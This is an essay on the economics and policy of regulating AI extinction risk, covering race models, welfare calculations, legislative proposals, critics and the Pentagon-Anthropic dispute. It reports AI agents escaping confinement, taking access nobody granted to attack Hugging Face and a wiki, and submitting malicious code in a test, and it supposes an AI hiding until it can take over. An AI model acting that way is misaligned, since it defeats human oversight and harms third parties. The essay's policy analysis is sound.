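Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that he worried the "invisible hand" would not keep people safe. Adam Smith used the phrase for the way people who pursue their own gain in a market can serve others without meaning to. According to Common Dreams' *‘Godfather of AI’ Demands Strict Regulations* (2024), Hinton said that the profit motive would not be enough to make AI safe and that only regulation could make big companies do more safety research.

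Hinton doesn't think anyone in the industry wants a disaster. He told Fortune that short-term profits drive the owners of AI companies and that researchers mostly work on problems that make them curious (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). Economists have a standard way of analysing this kind of incentive problem.

### A cost that falls on everyone else

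The pursuit of profit serves the public poorly when an activity has a negative externality, meaning harm to people other than those who decide on it. A factory may save money by dumping waste into a river, but the people downstream get the dirty water. Human extinction would be the most extreme externality. The owners of an AI company would keep much of the profit from success, but extinction would kill them along with about eight billion people who had no say.

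This could lead a sensible company to take a grave risk. Suppose a company with no rivals can earn 100 by working carefully, with a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone and wipes out its earnings. If it works fast, it can earn 110, but the chance of catastrophe rises to 10%. Its expected earnings are 98 if it is careful and 99 if it is fast, so it works fast and raises everyone's chance of being killed by eight percentage points for an expected gain of 1.

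The law usually deals with externalities by making those who cause harm pay for it, but a company can't pay more than it is worth. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). At that price, Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion would cover about 150,000 deaths, or fewer than one in 2,000 Americans. If everybody died, neither lawsuits nor compulsory insurance would work, because no courts or insurers would remain.

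Courts can still punish companies for smaller accidents, which may help where the same carelessness could also lead to a large one. Such penalties would probably make companies more careful about agents like those that escaped in the summer of 2026. But they only work if small accidents come first and someone can trace them, and an AI system that waited until it was strong enough to take over might not cause any small accidents beforehand.

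The people who run AI companies have a reason to be careful, since they would die too, but it may not be enough. Each of them may weigh only their own life, or their family's lives, against an enormous personal reward. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that the decision will probably rest with a few political leaders and heads of laboratories who, judging by their careers, are unusually willing to take risks. An executive who believes that a rival will build superintelligence anyway also gains little safety by holding back.

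### A race between two companies

Competition makes the problem worse, as another invented example shows. Two companies compete for a prize of 100. If both work at the same speed, each gets 50, but if only one works fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each company that works fast raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the prize.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Company A expects | Company B expects |
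|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 2% | 49 | 49 |
| A fast, B careful | 6% | 75.2 | 18.8 |
| Both fast | 10% | 45 | 45 |

If B is careful, A can raise its expected payoff from 49 to 75.2 by working fast. If B is fast, A can raise its payoff from 18.8 to 45 by doing the same. A gains 26.2 either way, and B faces the same choice. So both work fast, and each ends up with 45 instead of the 49 it would have had if both had been careful. The risk of catastrophe is also five times as high. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, applies the term to a company that considers pausing alone.

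Now suppose a government charges any company that works fast a penalty of 30. A company that works fast against a careful rival now gets 45.2, less than the 49 it would get by being careful. Against a fast rival, it gets 15 by working fast, less than the 18.8 it would get by being careful. Both companies therefore choose to be careful, neither pays the penalty, and each is better off than without the law. Any penalty above 26.2 has the same effect.

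This may be why some executives ask for rules while their companies keep racing. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that Donald Trump's resistance to greater oversight has put him at odds with Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. In the example, it is sensible to want a rule that binds everyone but refuse to follow it alone, so someone who takes that position isn't necessarily a hypocrite.

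In principle, the companies could agree to be careful without a government, provided each could check on the other. Voluntary pauses are a step in that direction. But an agreement between companies would only deal with the harm they do to each other. Suppose everyone else would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, a hundred times the prize. The two companies then lose 8 between them from the race, while everyone else loses 800 on average. Even when both companies are careful, removing the last 2% of risk would be worth only 1 to each of them but 200 to the rest of the world. If removing it cost each company 5, they would agree to leave it.

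The penalty also has to allow for companies that don't get caught. If inspectors catch only one fast company in five, the fine has to be above 131, more than the whole prize, to have the same effect. In that case, a government could inspect more often, punish executives personally, or stop dangerous work before it starts.

With these risks, even a small reward for speed, such as a 55 to 45 split in favour of the faster company, would lead both to work fast. This holds only if the companies think the danger is moderate. If A believed that working fast against a careful rival would bring a 40% chance of catastrophe, it would expect only 48 and would choose to be careful. So a company convinced of the danger may hold back without a law. But companies disagree about the risk, and the one that worries least can push the others to work faster.

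### A third company abroad

Many AI companies are outside the reach of any one government. Suppose a third company joins the race from another country, whose government does not penalize speed. As before, a fast company gets four times the share of a careful one, and each fast company adds four percentage points to the risk.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Each company at home expects | Company abroad expects |
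|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation, all fast | 14% | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Regulation at home only | 6% | 15.7 | 62.7 |
| Regulation in both countries | 2% | 32.7 | 32.7 |

Regulating only the companies at home still removes more than half of the risk, but their combined payoff falls from 57.3 to 31.3, and most of the prize goes abroad. Two governments that cared only about the prize would therefore both refuse to regulate, even though both would do better if they regulated together. The prisoner's dilemma between companies has become one between countries. Growiec and Prettner make a similar point about the United States and China, and say that solving the race within one country would fail if the others didn't cooperate.

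That is too pessimistic in this example, because a government can also care about its citizens' lives. Regulating alone costs the country 26 and lowers the risk by eight percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the country values its people's survival at more than 325, a little over three times the prize. At $10 million each, American lives are worth about $3.4 quadrillion in total, so not regulating would make sense for the United States only if the prize were worth over $1 quadrillion, or about 36 years of US output.

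That result assumes the foreign company is no more dangerous when it leads. If taking the lead raised its contribution to the risk from four percentage points to more than twelve, regulation at home would make the world less safe. A lead may also bring military power that a rival could use against the country that regulated, and that harm is hard to express in dollars. So the case for acting alone depends on how careful the foreign company would be and how its government would use a lead.

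### What economists think safety is worth

Economists have tried to work out how much risk a society should accept in return for the benefits of AI. They imagine a "benevolent social planner" who counts everyone's welfare, including the lives that a profit-seeking company leaves out.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones assumes that AI raises the growth of consumption to 10% a year but brings a fixed chance of extinction for each year of use. The planner should continue as long as

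yearly growth ÷ yearly risk > value of a year of life

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. For an average American, Jones puts it at about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. If the yearly risk is 1%, the left side is 10 and the planner goes ahead. If the risk is 2%, the left side is 5 and the planner never starts.

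People value their lives more as they get richer, so a planner who starts using AI will eventually stop. How soon depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. At a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the planner would then use AI for 40 years, until people were 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When risk aversion is 2, satisfaction can't rise above a fixed limit, and at the same yearly risk the planner would stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

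Jones also considers a risk that people face only once, when they first adopt the technology. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that the planner would accept.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If the satisfaction people get from wealth has a ceiling, even infinite wealth barely raises the extinction risk they can reasonably accept from AI. Longer lives raise it much more, because gaining years of life directly compensates for the chance of losing them. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases can therefore reasonably accept a far higher risk than someone who expects it only to make people rich.

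Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. He also assumes that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think the chance of extinction is much worse. Both choices make him too willing to accept risk.

Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter answer. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, that the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, and that risk aversion is 1.5. Their planner accepts a one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%, whereas the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. They also assume that growth this fast requires an AI takeover, because human decisions would slow it down. Anyone who thinks people could stay in charge and still get most of the benefits would reject that trade-off.

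Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28% depends heavily on risk aversion. It rises to 45% if risk aversion is 1 and drops to about 0.001% if risk aversion is 2. Jones's limit is 4.9% when risk aversion is 2. Most of the difference between the two papers comes from the value they put on a year of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against a subsistence minimum, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, people are 99.5% as satisfied as the formula allows, so more wealth would add almost nothing to their satisfaction, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes, the same formula would give a limit of about 16%.

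These models therefore can't be used to determine how much risk is too much for a government to accept. They are more useful for deciding how much to spend on safety, because large spending looks worthwhile even when the risk is low. Jones's 2025 paper assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, assumes that spending could remove half of that risk, and ignores the welfare of future generations. If a person's life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to them, which is more than US GDP per person. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. If the assumed risk is halved, the best level falls to 8.3%, and it was at least 1% in most of the cases Jones tried.

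The United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. That figure is out of date, but spending would have had to grow about 5,800-fold since then to reach 1% of US GDP.

Jones had to guess how much safety the money would buy, which is the weak point of his argument. He assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. If alignment is much harder than this assumes, or if too few people know how to work on it, the best level of spending could be close to zero even though the danger is real.

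In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner with risk aversion of 1 would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Because consumption in the model grows by 30% a year, this would only delay getting rich by about seven years, which seems a small sacrifice for removing that risk.

### From disclosure to outside audits

Advocates of intervention want very different things, and the stronger proposals need stronger beliefs about the risk.

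The mildest proposal would require developers to publish their safety rules and test results and to report serious incidents. OpenAI, which kept quiet about the agents that took over a page on a German wiki, would have had to report them. Disclosure doesn't remove the advantage of speed, so it wouldn't end the race in the example above unless customers, investors or governments acted on what they learned. But it would burden developers little, and someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% could support it just to reduce hacking.

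According to Ma, Hinton considers voluntary slowdowns better than nothing but not good enough, and wants the government to have independent evaluators test models. Hinton said that senators responded well to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which checks that medicines are safe before companies can sell them. Under such a system, the company has to show that its product is safe enough, rather than the public having to prove that it is dangerous.

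Hinton says regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. "The whole point of regulation is not to stop people developing things," he told the Atlantic. But a drug regulator can refuse to approve a drug, and a similar AI regulator would need the power to reject a model. That power is compatible with Hinton's view only if most models pass, or if companies can fix the ones that fail.

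Requiring approval before release makes sense only if tests can tell a safe model from a dangerous one and companies can't be trusted to assess their own models. A 1% risk is high enough to justify such testing, since no regulator would approve a medicine with a 1% chance of killing everyone. A bigger problem is that testing just before release may come too late. A medicine does no harm to the public while it sits in a laboratory, but an unreleased AI model can, as the Hugging Face attack showed, so evaluators would need to start work during training.

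Hinton put his case to senators at a closed briefing on 16 September 2026, and told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to act. He thinks the danger could be ten years away, but the earlier deadline could make sense if governments need rules in place before AI takes over most AI research, because there may be little time to write them afterwards. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled by 29 September, and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce one before the November election.

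Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants the companies' own safety frameworks to become compulsory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared standards. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Because the frameworks already cover some work before release, enforcing them would fill part of the gap that drug-style approval would leave.

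Supporters of Pachocki's proposal have to believe the frameworks are roughly right and the main problem is getting companies to follow them. Someone who thinks the thresholds are too lax would gain little from an auditor confirming that a company has met them. The auditors would also need the power to enforce their findings, because a company that could choose its auditor and ignore the report would still have the same reasons to hurry.

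### Agreements between governments

Paul Christiano thinks frontier developers can do a lot to reduce the risk on their own, but bringing it down to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. Pachocki also wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. International coordination matters because rules in one country can lower the risk but leave out the developers most likely to benefit from ignoring them, like the third company in the example above.

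People can support this proposal without accepting a particular estimate of the risk, but they do have to believe that developers in more than one country could soon build dangerous systems, and that governments could check whether other governments were keeping an agreement. A country with a lead of many years could slow down alone and lose little. If nobody could verify an agreement, each government would have the same reason to cheat as the companies in the race.

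In the example, both countries do better when both regulate, even if each counts only its own share of the prize, so they wouldn't have to trust each other or agree about much else. They would still have to agree on what counts as working too fast, and a country that is behind may see a joint slowdown as a way to keep it behind.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders floated a ban at the beginning of September 2026, saying that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", as quoted by Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. On 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill. It would do four main things:

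1. Permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence.
2. Pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has safety rules in place.
3. Require federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced system after the pause.
4. Commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban, using international agreements and export controls.

The Office of Senator Sanders says that offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and that companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The threat of prison addresses one limit of liability, because it can deter executives even when their company can't pay for the damage.

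Cappelletti reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, said the most likely outcome of the present course was an existential catastrophe. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

The definition of superintelligence may cause trouble even for supporters of a ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar than far exceeding the best humans at nearly everything. Pachocki already describes AI models as superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and a strict regulator might decide that the best models on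 sale match humans at enough other tasks to be illegal. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what people fear but hard to test for safely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also want a ban, but a worldwide one. They argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, so testing and audits can at best confirm that nobody should build it. People who are less pessimistic could also support a ban. Growiec and Prettner's planner would refuse even a 1% risk, because more wealth is worth so little to that planner. Others might think that no company has the right to take such a risk with other people's lives, however large the expected benefit.

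The case for a permanent ban also depends on believing either that the risk will never fall far enough or that people would be better off without superintelligence even if it were safe. Those who think researchers could solve alignment in twenty years have reason to support a long halt instead, with some way of ending it.

Even a temporary halt could lead to deaths that AI would have prevented by helping to find new cures. In Jones's example, AI halves a yearly death rate of 1%, so each year of delay would result in the deaths of roughly 0.5% of the population, or about 40 million people. If we count only people alive today and treat all their deaths as equally bad, a one-year halt would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. A halt that cut a 10% risk in half could therefore be justified for up to ten years. If the risk is only 0.38%,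 as the superforecasters estimated, even eliminating it would not justify a one-year halt.

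## The case against intervening on these grounds

Any calculation of how long a halt would be worthwhile assumes that the law would work roughly as intended. Many critics doubt this. They think legislators would aim at an imaginary danger, protect the largest companies, help foreign rivals, or give the state powers it would abuse. But few oppose all intervention. Most object to particular instruments, such as licences and bans, and several want governments to pass or enforce other laws.

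### Is there a danger to regulate?

Yann LeCun trusts designers to give machines safe goals and considers doom much less likely than nuclear war. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen argued that the theory of a killer AI is unscientific because its supporters can't say what would disprove it or how anyone would know that danger was near. Safety frameworks partly address this objection by setting thresholds meant to mark where the danger begins. But the objection still has some force, because forecasters who looked for a test that would settle their disagreement about the risk could not find one.

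The warnings of September 2026 brought similar complaints. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, finds them vague about every part of a standard formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is the chance of a harmful event, exposure is the value of what it threatens, and vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. In one popular story, AI helps someone make a virus that kills everyone. Benthall points out that the direct hazard is then the virus, and that if such a virus is possible, someone might make it a little later without AI. He supports regulating AI, but finds it odd that such stories cause alarm about AI and not about weak defences against pandemics.

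AI can still change the risk when something else, such as a virus, directly causes the deaths. If each person able to make the virus had a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it in any year, the yearly risk of a release would be about 0.1% with 1,000 such people and 63% if AI gave a million people the ability. Even delaying that spread would be valuable if researchers used the time to develop vaccines.

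Benthall treats an AI takeover separately and asks who would supply the chips and electricity, who would pay for them, and how people might sabotage the supply. Arguments about intelligence often skip these questions. One partial answer is that the agents Ajeya Cotra fears, hidden inside an AI company, could use the company's computers at its expense.

In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Michael Lind (2026) objects to comprehensive new laws for AI. He argues that there is no "one" AI, only tools with different uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and defence, so governments should rely mainly on existing laws in each sector and modify them where necessary. He is also sceptical of self-regulation, because most of the successful examples come from industries that can do the public relatively little harm. He cites Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission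 under Joe Biden, as unlikely allies. But Khan wrote that governments should pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing law, so she doesn't fully share his position.

Lind's approach suits most uses of AI. A medical regulator can judge a diagnostic tool better than a general AI agency could. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing and did not belong to any sector. Courts also mostly act after someone is harmed, which is too late to prevent extinction.

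Other critics suspect the motives of the people giving the warnings. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. In *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) think that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk may support a slowdown for selfish reasons, but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. That seems right. Possible selfish motives are a good reason to discount what executives say before a share sale, but they don't explain why Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and a warning given for selfish reasons can still be correct.

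Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in several copyright cases against AI companies, writes in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that stories of rogue AIs designing a virus mainly express fear and don't lead to realistic policy. But he considers the first part of the story, in which the AIs hack their way out of confinement, plausible and already happening.

### AI as a normal technology

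Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) presents the most developed alternative to the extinction warnings. They call AI "normal" because they think its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change, which they expect to take decades, and that people can stay in control throughout. They still expect those effects to be large, and compare AI to the industrial revolution.

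Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary caution to remove most dangerous systems early. If a robot were told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. Deception makes dangerous systems harder to catch, but they see this as an engineering problem, in which developers have the advantage that they can look inside the system.

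"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could establish whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements all but ruled out an impact. More observation is unlikely to show that the risk of nuclear war is zero. The distinction is useful, but it supports waiting only if the research will finish in time. Astronomers had seven years before the possible impact, a date that was fixed, whereas AI development could speed up and leave less time for research.

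Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the ability to limit harm when something goes wrong, instead of restricting who can develop AI. For example, they would counter AI-written scam emails by improving email filters and staff training rather than trying to make a model that refuses to write persuasive emails. Their proposals include legal duties, such as transparency for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. A review in Jotwell notes that they oppose only safety laws they consider too aggressive, such as a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

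They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes licences to build powerful models, export controls on chips, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think governments could not enforce such limits for long, because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. If only a few models remained, a flaw in one could affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

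But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, and that more open models could make one harder to control. They therefore recommend encouraging openness cautiously and being ready to change course.

Progress in 2026 has been much faster than most forecasters expected, but this alone does not refute this argument against intervening, which is about how fast society changes. For example, AI may find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect models to keep improving quickly and want to make bottlenecks such as drug testing more efficient.

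The summer's incidents are harder to reconcile with their view. The filter they describe works when people decide how much access to give a system, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face took access that nobody had given them. The public had not adopted the model mainly responsible, so slow adoption offered no protection. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, objects more generally that a technology can have gradual effects and still be unlike anything before it.

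The same incidents also support the case for resilience. Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. In the UK government's test, a volunteer maintainer refused the malicious code that Claude Mythos 5 had submitted. In both cases, people outside the laboratory did what the developers' or testers' controls had failed to do. These defences would be worth having even if governments also restricted development.

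In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) considers the theory he helped develop correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. In a first test by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents, which suggests that AI could not yet do open-ended research by itself.

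That result is reassuring about full automation but less so about the speed of research, because AI can accelerate research without doing all of it. METR thinks this has already happened at Anthropic. If Paul Christiano and the AI Futures Project are right about how soon full automation could come, governments may need to change course before the slow effects that Narayanan and Kapoor predict can appear.

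### Incumbents and foreign rivals

Andreessen's essay compares the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported it because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. He thinks some AI executives are like the bootleggers and want rules that would protect them from new competitors. Economists call the result regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules it wants from the officials who oversee it. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he has a financial interest too.

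Regulation can favour large companies even if nobody intends it, because many of its costs hardly depend on a company's size. Suppose every developer had to spend $10 million a year on audits. That would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $50 million. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by exempting small companies, few of which can afford to train frontier models, but exempting a small company that does train one would leave part of the danger unregulated.

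The companies' voluntary measures, such as OpenAI's extra monitoring, suggest that strict safeguards would be expensive. Publishing test results would cost far less. Cost is therefore a strong objection to requiring safeguards but a weak one to requiring disclosure.

Strict oversight doesn't always help careless companies. Narayanan and Kapoor note that among self-driving car companies, Waymo had the best safety record and stayed ahead, while Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence. But a hidden flaw in an AI model may be harder to see and to blame on somebody than a car crash, so customers and officials would be slower to punish it.

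Internationally, the objection is that domestic rules would hand the lead to developers abroad. Axios notes that Chinese companies are building powerful models, some of which anyone can use for free. If a rival keeps going at full speed, the time until the lead disappears is the lead in months divided by the fraction by which the rules slow the leaders.

| Present lead | Rules slow progress by 10% | Rules slow progress by 20% | Complete halt |
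|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 months | 15 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 60 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 120 months | 60 months | 12 months |

So the objection is serious against a long halt in one country, but much weaker against audits that slow developers by a tenth. The table probably exaggerates the danger, because rivals learn from the leaders' products and publications and would have less to copy if the leaders slowed. But a small lead could matter a lot if the first country to automate AI research then pulled far ahead.

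Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries will race to lower their safety standards, because most accidents harm the country that allows them. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never set off an arms race as nuclear weapons did. The comparison works for unreliable medical software, but an AI takeover would harm other countries too. Their essay also leaves out military AI, which many people who worry about losing the lead have in mind.

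*AI is not normal technology* argues that because AI is so unusual, the United States and its allies must keep control of its direction and not slow down their defences. Even someone who accepts the danger could therefore oppose intervention by one country alone. But a lead helps a country only if its developers can control what they build, since otherwise winning the race would only determine whose system takes over.

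### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can press an AI developer to remove limits, as a dispute over military use of Anthropic's Claude shows. People who distrust companies often assume that a government would be more careful, and the dispute is evidence against that assumption.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance AI would make possible.

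According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

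Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then told companies that do business with the military to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had justified the designation, wrote to Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

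Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, makes a serious argument for the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He says a company can refuse the military's business, but can't become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president, but not the head of Anthropic. This argument is similar to the objection that companies are taking risks on everyone's behalf.

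Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
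| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining objection was that it did not trust Anthropic. The judge ruled that punishing the company for criticising the government violated the right to free speech.

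The appeals court decided the case under the broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it could not switch Claude off remotely. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military can't use old versions indefinitely. It accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that they did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only deliberate subversion and deception. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

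On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

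The dispute gives good reason to fear a government with wide discretion over AI. Officials punished a developer for keeping limits it considered necessary for safety, and the only written justification was a four-page memo that Michael completed after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. In June the government also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. If a department had to approve every advanced model, it could make similar demands as a condition. It would also have a conflict of interest, since the government wants to use those models for war and surveillance.

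But the dispute is a poor argument for having no AI regulation. The Pentagon used old procurement powers, which it would have even if Congress never passed an AI safety law. Suppliers' own restrictions gave Americans little protection, because the government could choose another supplier. A promise to stay within "all lawful uses" protects Americans only as far as the law does, so people worried about surveillance have a reason to want Congress to restrict the government.

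The two rulings also show how much a law's wording can matter. One definition required an adversary, while the other covered anyone who might manipulate a product. Legislators who fear abuse can define the danger narrowly, require officials to give their reasons first, and let a developer appeal before a penalty takes effect. These safeguards would slow a regulator in an emergency, so a law might allow short emergency orders that expire unless a court renews them.

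### If the extinction estimates were right

If the chance of extinction within ten years were about 10% and regulation could reduce it, some of the objections would be much weaker, but others would still affect which laws made sense.

| Objection | What it opposes | If the risk were 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is too remote or vague | Any law aimed at extinction | Fails, though laws would still need clear definitions |
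| Existing laws are enough | New laws specific to AI | Mostly fails, because courts act too late |
| Resilience is better than restriction | Licences and limits on open models | Resilience remains useful, but is no longer a reason to avoid restriction |
| Rules protect incumbents | Expensive requirements | Survives as a cost worth reducing |
| Other countries would take the lead | Strict rules in one country | Survives, and favours international agreements |
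| The state would abuse its power | Wide official discretion | Survives |

The objection about state power is the hardest to outweigh, because a permanent dictatorship could also be an existential catastrophe. Suppose a licensing law would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 6%. If both outcomes were equally bad, the law would make the world less safe if it raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by five percentage points, but would be well worth having if it raised that chance by one point.

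The size of the extinction risk also matters. If that risk were 1% and the same law cut it to 0.6%, an extra half a percentage point of risk from dictatorship would outweigh the benefit. So someone with a high estimate can reasonably support giving the state more power than someone with a low one, but both need to consider who would hold it. Disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers give officials little power to abuse, so people on both sides of the argument about extinction can support them.

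## What governments have required so far

Three American states have enacted laws that require disclosure and incident reporting, and two of them, California and Illinois, also protect whistleblowers. The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements, apart from one abrupt use of export controls. The European Union has the strongest formal powers, but it has been able to use them only since August 2026.

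Someone worried about losing control of AI would ask five questions about each measure: is it binding, does it cover models that a company uses internally before release, does anyone independent test those models, can anyone order a halt, and does it bind foreign rivals? The second question is important because the main model behind the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release.

### California's SB 53

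California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to undergo yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose recommendations led to SB 53. An analysis for the California Legislature described the new bill as "much narrower", with a "very light-touch approach".

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They have to:

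1. Publish a safety framework and follow it.
2. Publish a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model.
3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
4. Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
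5. Give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish them for doing so.

The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, a threshold far below extinction.

The first duty matters most because it makes a company's voluntary framework legally binding, and California can fine the company for breaking it. But the company still writes the framework and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, and the law does not forbid such a change.

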